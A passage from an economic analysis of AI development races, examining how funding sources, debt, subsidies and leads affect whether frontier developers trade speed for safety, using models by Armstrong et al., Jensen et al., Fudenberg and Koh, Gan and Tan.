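In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen gave a general reason to doubt that firms use spare money well. He focused on free cash flow, the cash left over when a firm has paid for every project that earns more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would like to have this money, but managers would rather keep it, because a bigger company brings them more power and often more pay, and because keeping it means they don't have to ask investors for permission. His main example was the oil industry, which had plenty of cash after the price rises of the 1970s. Oil companies kept exploring when the returns no longer justified it, and bought businesses in fields such as retailing and office equipment.

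Schroth and Szalay mostly describe a different situation from Jensen's, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In Schroth and Szalay's account, a firm's own cash improves its effort, but that firm needs the extra money for a project it already has, while Jensen's firm has run out of good projects.

If Jensen is right, a rich AI leader may well spend its slack on unnecessary data centres or acquisitions. Some of that waste would also add to its capabilities, so it would look like evidence for the acceleration hypothesis even if nobody had decided to race. But a safety margin also costs more than profit alone would justify, so a strict shareholder would object to that too. The weak supervision that lets managers waste money also lets them be more careful than their investors want. Whether they are depends on whether they prefer a safer product or a bigger company.

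Jensen's remedy for wasted cash was debt, because a firm that owes interest can't keep the cash. Debt would stop the waste, but it could also remove the leader's safety margin.

### Which money can wait?

The source of the money also affects the timing of a release. The table shows where the pressure comes from in each case, based on the reasoning above.

| Source of money | Main pressure to release | What would relieve it |
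|---|---|---|
| Retained profit | A rival's threat to the business that earns the profit | Owners who accept a lower return |
| Venture equity | The need to show progress before the next funding round | Enough cash to postpone the round |
| Debt | Interest and repayments due on fixed dates | Long repayment terms, or income from other products |
| Supplier finance | Promises to buy chips or computing power | A right to postpone the purchases |
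| Public listing | A fall in the share price when a delay becomes known | Founders or trustees who control the votes |

Retained profit leaves managers the most freedom, since they need nobody's approval to spend it. Venture investors buy a share of a young company, with no fixed date for repayment. But they often invest one round at a time, which is the arrangement that the rival in Bolton and Scharfstein's model exploits. So a delay that might do little harm just after a funding round could ruin the company if it came shortly before the next one.

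Debt can also give a company's owners a reason to release a model before it is fixed. Suppose a company owes 90. If it releases the model now, the company will be worth either 160 or 20, with equal probability, depending on whether something goes wrong. If it waits to fix the model, it will be worth 100 for certain. Waiting is better overall, because releasing now yields only 90 on average. But the owners would get 10 by waiting, whereas releasing gives them an even chance of 70 or nothing, which is worth 35 on average. Because the lenders bear most of the loss if the release goes badly, the owners prefer to release, though they would wait if the company had no debt.

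Lenders know about this temptation and write conditions into their loans to restrain it. Spiegel's notes show that poorer borrowers need such conditions more, because they owe more and so have more to gain at the lender's expense. But a condition that forbids extra borrowing doesn't improve safety, and a lender worried about repayment might even insist on an early release.

Economists disagree about whether debt generally makes firms compete more aggressively. Povel and Raith (2004) list models in which it does and others in which it has the opposite effect. Schroth and Szalay cite one study in which higher debt softened competition among supermarkets and another in which it reduced research spending. A heavily indebted AI developer might do less research on its next model and still hurry to sell its current one.

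In supplier finance, which is common in AI, a chipmaker or cloud company invests in a developer, which then spends much of the money on the investor's products. The supplier profits when the developer uses more compute, even if the resulting model is never released. It therefore has more reason to object to a pause in training than to a delay in release, and it might not mind if the developer used the same chips for safety research. But if a long contract commits the developer to paying for computing power whether or not it uses it, any pause will be expensive, and the developer will need revenue to cover the bill.

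Listing on a stock exchange relieves some pressures and adds others. A private company can raise large sums only now and then. In Hartman-Glaser, Mayer and Milbradt's *Waiting for Capital* (2021), a firm with infrequent access to public markets relies in between on a rich but costly backer, who takes on more of the firm's risk when its cash runs low. A listed company can sell new shares more easily, and impatient shareholders can sell their shares but cannot withdraw their money from the company. But a listed company has to report its results regularly, so investors may notice a missed release within months, and its staff may hold shares that lose value when that happens.

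Most large developers combine several of these sources, and the bills due first can determine their timetable. A company with $30 billion in the bank and $25 billion of chip purchases to pay for this year has less money to fund a delay than one with $10 billion and no such commitments.

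## If competitors choose once between speed and safety, does more money make the leader safer?

The economic models covered so far explain how hard competitors work and how they pay for it, but they leave out the risk that a competitor causes a catastrophe. Three models of AI development include that risk. In each, competitors choose once between speed and safety, and then one of them wins. A competitor can't get ahead first and slow down later, because that would require a model with several periods.

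### Turning a lead into safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) is the earliest of the three papers. In its model, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first advanced AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk, because those teams never finish.

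A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. Its enmity, *e*, is how much worse it considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ. Undercutting the leader by just enough is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*. It gains by undercutting if

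*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. If it chose 0.5, the laggard could undercut it and win with a level just under 0.3. Winning that way would be worth about 0.3 to the laggard, while losing would be worth only 0.1. When the leader chooses 0.25, undercutting and losing are both worth 0.05 to the laggard, so it gains nothing by undercutting. At the same enmity, a gap of 0.4 would allow the leader a safety level of 0.5, and a gap of 0.8 would allow complete safety.

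The formula gives the leader's best possible outcome. A laggard that expects to lose loses nothing by choosing a very low safety level, which forces the leader to lower its own. With a gap of 0.2, any safety level from 0.2 to 0.25 can be an equilibrium, though both teams prefer 0.25.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the laggard's matters in this calculation. Even a leader that didn't care who won would stay at a safety level of 0.25, because at a higher level it would lose to a team at about 0.05. So if investors make a company more desperate to win, they reduce the leader's safety only when that company is the laggard.

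### Who gets the money?

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) interpret capability in this model as the speed a firm can reach with its "talent, money, and other resources", so extra funding can raise *c*. If funding adds 0.1 to each team's capability, the gap stays at 0.2 and the leader's safety stays at 0.25. The leader's safety rises to 0.375 if only the leader gets the same funding, and falls to 0.125 if only the laggard does.

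A large enough grant to the laggard reverses the effect. An extra 0.4 would put the laggard ahead by 0.2, so the race would be as safe as before but with a new leader. A larger grant would make the race safer than before.

Giving both teams the same amount of extra money leaves the leader's safety unchanged only if that money buys each team the same amount of capability. Suppose instead that capability rises by a fixed amount each time a budget doubles, and that the teams have $100 billion and $20 billion. Giving each another $20 billion would reduce the leader's budget advantage from fivefold to threefold and shrink the capability gap by about a third. The leader's safety would fall unless its lead was big enough for it to remain completely safe. Doubling both budgets would leave the gap unchanged.

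This result is weaker support for the slack hypothesis than it looks, because a team in the model gains nothing by finishing earlier or winning by a wider margin. The leader therefore turns its whole advantage into safety, and the acceleration hypothesis can't come true under those assumptions.

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is *μ*/(*n* + 1), so the race is usually closer when there are more teams. If *μ* is 0.5 and enmity is 0.8, the average chance of avoiding disaster is 21% with two teams and 10% with five. The race is safer when *μ* is higher, because capability then matters more relative to cutting corners.

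They therefore suggest encouraging teams to merge, favouring technical approaches in which recklessness gains little, and reducing enmity through trust, joint projects and shared technology. But sharing technology may also help the laggard catch up. If it halves both the enmity and the gap, the leader's safety doesn't change. Surprisingly, teams in the model are safest when they know nobody's capabilities, including their own.

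Bova and colleagues study a way to reduce enmity without narrowing the gap. Under a "windfall clause", firms promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. If they pledge half and value the donations as much as their own profits, losing is half as bad for them, so an enmity of 0.8 falls to 0.4. A leader with a gap of 0.2 can then raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.5, as much as if the gap had doubled. If the firms instead consider the donations 40% as bad as a disaster, safety rises only to 0.4.

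*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence about whether people use a lead this way. In the experiment, pairs of volunteers played a repeated race. Each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end. That risk could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

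The main planned comparison found no difference in unsafe choices between the two higher-risk groups. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, players who were ahead tended to choose the unsafe move less often, and players who were behind chose it more often. The effect of being ahead was narrowly statistically significant, and only when the analysis adjusted for each player's opening move. It applied to players who had just moved safely. For those who had just moved unsafely, the estimates were in the opposite direction.

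I think this is weak support for the idea that a lead makes people more careful. The volunteers risked only their own winnings, whereas a disaster in the model harms everyone. They also got ahead partly by taking risks, so the experiment can't show how a team would behave if money had put it ahead.

### When developers buy their compute

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competitors decide how much compute to buy. Each competitor pays a price *r* per unit and divides what it buys between performance and safety. Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

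*p* = *B* × *X*ₚᵝ

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛᵅ / *p*ᶿ

where *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute it uses for each. *A* and *B* measure how productive it is, while *α* and *β* determine how quickly the returns to extra compute diminish. The exponent *θ* determines how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. A high *θ* means a heavy "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an unsafe one.

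A competitor's chance of winning is its share of total performance. Its safety, *s*, is the odds that it doesn't cause a disaster, so *s* = 19 means a 95% chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, any competitor can cause a disaster. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless a disaster happens, in which case nobody gets the prize and every competitor loses *d*.

Jensen and colleagues find that when identical competitors all get cheaper compute, they become safer if *θ* is below *α*/*β* and less safe if it is above, while their safety doesn't change if the two are equal. For example, suppose *α* and *β* are both ½ and both uses of compute double. The odds of safety improve by 19% if *θ* is 0.5, but worsen by 16% if it is 1.5.

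As compute gets cheaper for just one competitor, safety can first fall and then rise. The subsidised competitor at first buys more compute for both performance and safety, since both help it to collect the prize. If the safety tax is heavy, the added performance raises the risk of disaster more than the added safety work lowers it. But once the competitor is almost certain to win, more performance hardly improves its chances, so it uses its cheap compute to avoid a disaster. By then its rival has almost no chance of winning and mainly wants to avoid the loss *d*, so the rival becomes more careful too.

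The table shows a worked example with *α* = *β* = ½, *θ* = 3, *d* = 0.1 and equal productivities. When prices are equal, each competitor has a 95% chance of not causing a disaster.

| Subsidised competitor's price, compared with its rival's | Its chance of winning | Its chance of not causing a disaster | Rival's chance of not causing a disaster | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 9.8% |
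| 27% | 60% | 93.2% | 94.7% | 11.7% |
| 4% | 70% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 12.2% |
| 0.15% | 80% | 94.2% | 95.4% | 10.2% |

The subsidy has to be very large before it reduces the risk. Even when the subsidised competitor pays less than a five-hundredth of its rival's price, the risk is slightly higher than with no subsidy. The risk falls to about 6% if compute is close enough to free that the subsidised competitor wins 90% of the time. These numbers depend heavily on *θ*, and the initial rise in risk disappears if *θ* is low enough.

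The third row also shows that a safety budget can be misleading. When the subsidised competitor pays 4% of its rival's price for compute, it uses about 50 times as much compute for safety as it did at equal prices, and five times as much for performance. Safety's share of its compute rises from 16% to 66%. But it is still more likely to cause a disaster than it was at equal prices, because its better-performing system is so much harder to make safe.

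Most of the added risk in this example comes from the subsidised competitor. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, emphasises the rival's reaction instead. According to the summary, a small advantage can be especially dangerous because a laggard that could still catch up may trade safety for performance.

Jensen and colleagues make two assumptions that may make a large subsidy look better than it is. The first is that the prize has a fixed value, so a competitor that is sure of winning gains nothing from more performance. They acknowledge that their result wouldn't strictly hold if developers valued getting advanced AI sooner. The second is that competitors can't enter or leave the race, so a heavily subsidised leader never attracts a new challenger or drives its rival out. They tested their results by computing equilibria for many combinations of parameters,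 and describe the results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs.

### Choosing whom to subsidise

Most governments couldn't offer one company compute at a tiny fraction of its rival's price. Jensen and colleagues also compare smaller subsidies that halve the usual price for one competitor. In their model, the competitor that gets more performance from the same compute is the closest to a leader.

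With a moderately heavy safety tax, subsidising this leader is the best option in their example, because it reduces the pressure on the leader, whereas subsidising the laggard narrows the gap. If the tax is heavier still, it remains better to subsidise the leader than the laggard, but giving no subsidy is safer than either. If the tax is light and any competitor can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the laggard than the leader, because both are then willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the laggard to skimp on it.

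Under many combinations of parameters, it is safer to subsidise the competitor that expects to lose less from a disaster. Subsidising the more careful competitor can backfire, because its reckless rival may cut corners to keep up. Subsidising the reckless competitor eases the pressure on it, and the careful one won't sacrifice much safety in response.

Jensen and colleagues find a clearer case for backing the careful competitor when the two disagree about how difficult safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and one competitor thinks safety is trivially easy, it is safer to subsidise the other. When the disagreement is smaller, there is no reliable rule for which one to subsidise.

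A subsidy without conditions affects safety only through these reactions. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* therefore suggests that a conditional subsidy, such as a discount for developers that pass a safety audit, would probably be much better. Such a discount could reward safety work directly, whether or not the recipient was ahead.

### When every firm has more to spend

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety reduces the risk of an existential catastrophe but delays AGI.

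More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Their effect on the risk of a catastrophe, given that somebody achieves AGI, depends on how many firms are racing. Below a critical number of firms, each firm expects to gain from somebody achieving AGI, and more resources reduce this risk. Above that number, each firm expects to lose from AGI but races anyway, and more resources increase the risk.

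It can be rational for a firm to race even at an expected loss, because dropping out doesn't protect it from a catastrophe that a rival causes. As Dziuda put it in an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), firms may as well take part and "hope to be the one that wins".

A toy model of a race shows how more money can make the leader either safer or less safe. Suppose each firm has a fixed budget, and if it wins, the chance of disaster equals the share of its budget it spent on speed. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, while a disaster is worth −1 to every firm. A firm's chance of discovery per year is proportional to its spending on speed, and firms discount gains and losses by about 10% a year. A firm with the smaller budget in the table would have a 10% annual discovery rate if it spent everything on speed.

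| Number of firms | Risk with small budgets | Risk with budgets ten times as large | Average wait with small budgets | Average wait with large budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 21 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% | 6 years | 7 months |

As in Grossman and Shapiro's research race, each firm compares winning now with continuing in an unfinished race. Bigger budgets bring the end of the race closer, so each firm discounts the result it expects less heavily. With two firms, the expected result is a gain, so bringing it closer makes continuing more attractive and gives each firm less reason to hurry. With six, each firm bears the full risk of disaster but has only a one-in-six chance of the prize, so the expected result is a loss. Bringing that loss closer makes continuing less attractive, so each firm tries harder to be the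 one that at least gets the prize.

The critical number of three is specific to this example and isn't a forecast for AI. It would be four if each firm's loss from a disaster were only half the value of success. The changes in risk are also small compared with the tenfold increase in budgets, which mostly makes AGI arrive sooner.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result is about giving more money to every firm, whereas a funding advantage gives more to one. In the toy race with six firms, these changes have opposite effects on the overall risk of disaster. If only one firm's budget grows tenfold, it wins 59% of the time, and its risk of causing a disaster if it wins falls from 27.4% to 20.5%. The other five become more reckless, each with a 28.5% risk if it wins, but they win less often, and the overall risk falls to 23.8%. If all six budgets grow tenfold, the overall risk rises to 29.1%.

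The rich firm is safer because it expects to win eventually, so it loses less by moving slowly. This supports the slack hypothesis without a technological lead, since nobody is ahead when the toy race begins. But in the toy race, the firm must spend its whole budget on either speed or safety, and safety doesn't become harder as systems improve. Neither assumption holds in Jensen and colleagues' model.

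According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more firms make the race faster and riskier, so mergers can help. Restricting resources can help when there are many firms, but may be counterproductive when there are few. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris, suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them so that they have room for both safety and capabilities. A public project that puts safety first could also encourage private firms to be more cautious.

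They also find that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its rivals should slow down too. This could give a rich leader an extra reason to be careful, because its restraint would make its rivals less dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that this effect is limited in a model where labs choose what share of their compute to use for capability research. When one lab adopts the slower pace that would be best for the labs as a group, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls much less than under a rule binding everyone.

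### An endowment or a purchase?

The models' conclusions about money differ partly because they represent it differently. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, capability is an endowment, a fixed stock that each team starts with. Funding can change this stock before the race, but a team can't buy more during the race or hold money back from it. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool of industry resources, which is also an endowment. In both models, whatever a competitor doesn't use for speed goes into safety.

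In Jensen and colleagues' model, competitors buy their compute, so they can choose to buy less. A richer competitor facing a weaker rival might save the money instead of spending it on safety, as the richer player in the research lottery could. If compute becomes cheaper, competitors can also race on a much larger scale.

But the distinction doesn't explain the whole disagreement. Suppose both competitors in the worked example with the heavy safety tax received their compute as a fixed stock, and the stock doubled. Each one's chance of causing a disaster would still rise, from 5% to about 7%. They would put more compute into safety, but not enough to offset the risk added by putting more into performance. This effect disappears if risk depends only on how a competitor divides its compute, as in the toy race.

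A real developer's capital is part endowment and part purchase. The data centres it has already built are close to an endowment for this year, because it can't quickly add to them and still has to pay for them if they sit idle. It can move some of their chips from training to safety research, provided its customers don't need them. Next year's chips are a purchase. A fall in the developer's cost of capital this month would therefore barely change how much compute it has now, but could lead it to order far more. The models that treat capital as an endowment are better guides to how a developer will use the chips it has, and the purchase model is a better guide to how many it will order.

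## Would a leader that is ahead ever stop and wait for safety to catch up?

In models where the race unfolds over time, a developer can get ahead and then slow down. These models are therefore better than one-shot models for working out when a leader would wait and what it would lose by waiting.

### Keeping level with safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment, where 1 is racing and 0 is a pause. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. The risk of disaster at any moment depends on the more advanced firm's capability. It is zero when that capability is at or below the threshold, and above the threshold it usually rises with the distance between them. Even a reckless laggard therefore adds no risk until it catches up. A disaster permanently ends both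 firms' profits.

Development costs nothing in this model. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. If *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, a 0.1 advance in capability raises a firm's own profit by 22% and cuts its rival's by about 10%.

Pacing means advancing at speed *g*, along the threshold, which carries no risk. A firm that paces instead of racing gives up 1 − *g* of speed. If its rival races on, the firm's profit grows more slowly by (1 − *g*)*α*. If the rival paces too, the loss is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's slowdown offsets part of the firm's own. Whether pacing is worthwhile depends on how these losses compare with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make endless racing from the threshold as bad as it is under the actual hazard.

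| Effective hazard | If *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½ | Equilibrium for firms that start level on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the two cut-offs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 1 | Pacing, but not endless racing |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more if they both paced, but racing is still the best reply to a rival that always races. Neither can reach the better outcome by slowing down alone.

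### When a small leader refuses

If one firm is ahead, the laggard races to catch up. The leader's best plan is to race to some distance above the threshold and then pause until safety or its rival catches up. That distance may be zero, in which case a leader at the threshold stops racing at once. A leader that is too far above the threshold never stops, because safety would take too long to catch up.

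In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, the effective hazard is 0.9, which is in the middle range, and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of 0.1. Racing forever is worth 0.3448 per unit of the leader's initial profit. If the leader paces until its rival catches up and both firms then race, it gets 0.3396. It therefore refuses to slow down, because it would give up its whole lead for a short safe period.

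The leader's refusal depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. If the rival would match its pace, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370, and the leader would accept it. A little evidence suggests that people respond to a rival's restraint. In the exploratory analysis of Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment, the most robust predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round.

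### Does a longer lead help?

Fudenberg and Koh prove that, in their pacing equilibrium, a longer lead never turns a leader that would race into one that would pause, as long as its distance above the threshold stays the same.

The example shows why. Pacing alone for ever, while a rival races up from behind, is worth 0.333 to the leader. Pacing together is worth 0.4. Slowing down is worth a mixture of the two, which for a lead of *G* is

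0.333 + 0.067 × e^(−6*G*).

A leader with a longer lead spends more time pacing alone before its rival joins it. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, pacing alone and then with the rival is worth less than the 0.345 from racing, so the leader races forever, even though its rival would have been willing to pace. Above the upper cut-off, pacing alone beats racing, so a leader on the threshold slows down however long its lead.

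Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion because, in their one-shot model, a team gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, nobody ever wins, and any increase in the lead raises profit.

In an earlier model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms race at the same speed until each one stops for good. A firm that stops early, perhaps because it has run out of money, can never catch up. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, and may increase it. For example, suppose two firms split a market in proportion to their technology. If they are level, a 1% advance raises a firm's revenue by 0.5%. If the rival has stopped and is now half as advanced as the survivor, the same advance raises the survivor's revenue by only 0.33%. The survivor therefore stops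 at a lower hazard than it would if they were level.

So a long lead reduces the pressure to keep advancing if the leader mainly competes for customers its rival might otherwise win, but not if its better models keep opening new markets. The second case is closer to the exponential profits in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. AI developers hope for both kinds of gain, and the gains from new markets get larger if AI can do a growing share of all work.

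### Seeing the rival stop

The results of both models depend on what firms can see. In *Racing to Ruin*, if firms see each other stop immediately, a firm that stops at the right moment can count on its rival to follow. If they find out only after a delay, each firm would rather stop second, once it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. A firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop also keeps racing in every equilibrium, even if both would have been glad to stop.

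*Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents secrecy as a lag between building a model and releasing it. During that lag, a firm that breaks a shared pace can build a lead before its rival notices. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and the other numbers stay the same, pacing survives only when the lag is shorter than about 0.61 units of time, which is long enough to build a secret lead of 0.3. A firm that could buy a higher top speed would build a bigger secret lead in the same time, so a funding gap would make prompt disclosure more important.

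### The hurdle for one more month

Time in these models has no natural unit, but Gan's racing model measures it in months. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three identical labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to devote to capability research throughout the period. If all of them choose 50%, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

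Slower research gives labs time to learn more about safety, which lowers the cumulative hazard, the total of the monthly hazards over the period. Gan asks how large the fall must be before a lab accepts one more month of delay. If the three labs acted as one, the hurdle would be 0.25%, meaning that cumulative hazard would have to fall by 0.0025. That is simply the monthly discount rate. For a lab in the race, the hurdle is

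*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *N* is the number of labs and *r* is the discount rate. The prize's share of everything at stake is *π*, and *κ* measures how strongly the prize depends on finishing early. With Gan's numbers, the hurdle comes to 8.3%, or 33 times as much. Each lab causes a third of the hazard and counts only that third, which raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 0.75%. The contest for the prize adds the other 7.5 points.

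A common rule for all labs would stretch the takeoff period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If one lab adopted the same slow pace alone, its rivals would cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. One lab's restraint would therefore achieve 27% of the reduction in risk that the common rule would.

Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose 50%, so the 8.3% doesn't show how hard real labs compete. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the hurdle falls to 1.7%, which is still about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Both results depend on labs being able to get ahead. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could gain a lead, and all would slow to the common pace.

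### The price of spending a lead

Gan's labs start level, but the same contest formula can put a price on a lead. A lab that will finish *L* months before two level rivals wins the prize with probability

e^(*κL*) / (e^(*κL*) + 2),

where *κ* is 0.075. A lab 12 months ahead wins with a probability of 55%. If it spends six of those months, the probability falls to 44%.

Suppose the prize is worth three times the lab's other stake, which the lab keeps, win or lose, if there is no catastrophe. Waiting six months then lowers the expected value of surviving from 2.65 to 2.32 times that other stake, and discounting takes off another 1.5%. Waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by about 0.15, which would mean cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 71%, or from 25% to 13%. These figures are illustrative, since they rest on Gan's assumed numbers and hold the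 rivals' plans fixed.

| Lead before waiting | Chance of winning | Chance after spending six months | Fall in cumulative hazard needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 44% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 12 months | 55% | 44% | 0.15 |
| 24 months | 75% | 66% | 0.10 |
| 36 months | 88% | 83% | 0.06 |

A leader loses less by waiting here when its lead is long, because a lab that is almost certain to win has little to lose by letting its rivals come closer. But the loss from a given wait is nearly the same for any lead of up to a year. If American developers are only a few months apart, as Amodei says, a somewhat longer lead would not noticeably reduce what the leader loses by waiting.

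Whether six months can reduce the hazard enough depends on how the leader uses them. Each lab causes a third of the industry's cumulative hazard, so the leader has to cut the whole 0.15 from its own 0.46. Suppose the leader is at the start of the takeoff period and its rivals are a year behind.

If the lab loses the six months by doing research more slowly throughout, the industry's hazard falls by about 0.14, which is not quite enough. A pause at the start works better, because what the lab learns about safety during the pause protects every later model. If the lab's compute stops growing while it waits, a six-month pause lowers the hazard by about 0.18.

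If the lab keeps buying chips at the usual rate, it can pause for about 13 months and still finish only six months late, because it has far more compute when it restarts. The hazard then falls by about 0.24. On these assumptions, a leader that can afford new chips during a pause can pause for more than twice as long, with the same lead, as one that can't.

The leader would stop and wait only if the risk of catastrophe were high. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% and competition were just as intense, the leader's own share of the hazard would be only about 0.10. Removing all of it would not make up for losing six months of lead.

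### Deploying before the rival

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper by the finance researcher David Tan, makes a bleaker prediction. In its model, two identical players decide whether to deploy an advanced AI. The first to deploy it takes the prize, but a disaster hurts both equally, whoever causes it.

Suppose the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 200, and the system has a 50% chance of being safe. A player that deploys first can expect to lose 60. A player that lets its rival go first can expect to lose 100, so deploying first is better. Making the disaster worse doesn't change this, because it lowers both payoffs by the same amount. A player will deploy first whenever the prize is worth more than 20, even though it can expect to gain from deploying only when the prize is worth more than 220. Tan calls the range between 20 and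 220 the "suicide region".

The risk of disaster cancels out of the leader's decision only if its rival would otherwise immediately deploy an equally dangerous system. A leader that is ahead has time before its rival can deploy. In Tan's model, each further period of safety research halves the remaining chance of failure. If it took a year to reach a 50% chance of safety, another year would raise it to 75%. A leader with a secure lead of a year could therefore wait and expect to gain 15 instead of losing 60.

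Tan also finds that safety work can make a player more determined to go first. If a player believes its own system is 75% safe and its rival's only 50%, the value of going first rises by 50, because the player expects to prevent a more dangerous deployment. A rich leader that had spent heavily on safety might see this as a reason to hurry.

### Adding unequal funding

None of these models gives the competitors unequal funding. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have the same top speed and develop for free, Gan's labs have the same compute, and Tan's players are identical. But we can change the inputs that money would affect, one at a time, and see what follows.

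Money that buys speed makes the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model more inclined to race. In their example, doubling the leader's top speed while its rival's stays the same raises the value of racing from 0.345 to about 0.40. That is more than the 0.37 the leader would get by slowing down for a rival willing to pace with it. Letting the rival catch up and then pulling away again would also be worth only about 0.37. A faster leader can rebuild its lead more easily, but it also gives up more each month it waits.

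Cheap capital has the opposite effect if it makes the leader more patient. If the leader discounts future profits at a rate of 2 instead of 3, racing is worth 0.472 to it, while pacing until its rival catches up and then racing is worth 0.481. So the leader slows down at first, even though its rival never does. This result depends on the hazard rising as the race goes on, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous stages. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, patience doesn't change the cut-offs.

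A rich leader might also pay for faster safety progress. With a constant hazard of 0.9, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the upper cut-off from 1 to 0.8, and endless racing would no longer be an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh hold *g* fixed, so firms in their model cannot make that investment.

In Gan's racing model, quadrupling a lab's compute doubles the pace of its research. A lab with four times its rivals' compute could finish in about 11 months instead of 18. Or it could still take 18 months, cut capability research from 50% of its compute to 12.5%, and move the freed 37.5% to safety research. If every lab had that much compute and did this, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%. With one such lab and two ordinary ones, it would fall only to 65%, because the two ordinary labs would still cause most of the hazard.

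A company that is rich because of an existing business has another reason to wait, because it has more to lose in a catastrophe and depends less on the prize. If the 12-month leader's other stake were twice as large, the hazard would need to fall by only 0.11, instead of 0.15, to justify waiting six months. Investors who expect a bigger prize would raise the required fall again.

### A leader with more compute than its follower

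A companion model of two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) comes closer to representing a funding gap. The follower is six months behind and has less compute. It advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which is called diffusion and at first accounts for 81% of its progress. If the leader halts, the follower has less and less left to copy and has to rely on its own slow research, so it needs 12 months to close the six-month gap.

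A follower that has as much compute as the leader and progresses only through its own research would need 4.4 months to catch up. That is less than the six-month lead because the follower makes the same progress with more compute than the leader had at the time. The visible lead is six months in both cases, but the leader with the resource advantage can wait almost three times as long before it loses first place.

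The leader could slow down instead of halting completely. If both countries' compute grows at the same rate, it can stay ahead indefinitely by spending about 0.86% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. It could therefore cut almost all of this research without losing first place. But its lead would shrink, and so would the time it could later pause without being overtaken.

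In this model, one country's restraint can reduce the risk far more than one lab's. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29%, close to the 27% if both pause. This result depends on the strong assumption that the danger from both countries ends once either one completes the takeoff. Without it, even a 24-month pause by both countries would leave the chance of catastrophe at 79% instead of 7%, because the follower would still have to get through its own dangerous period.

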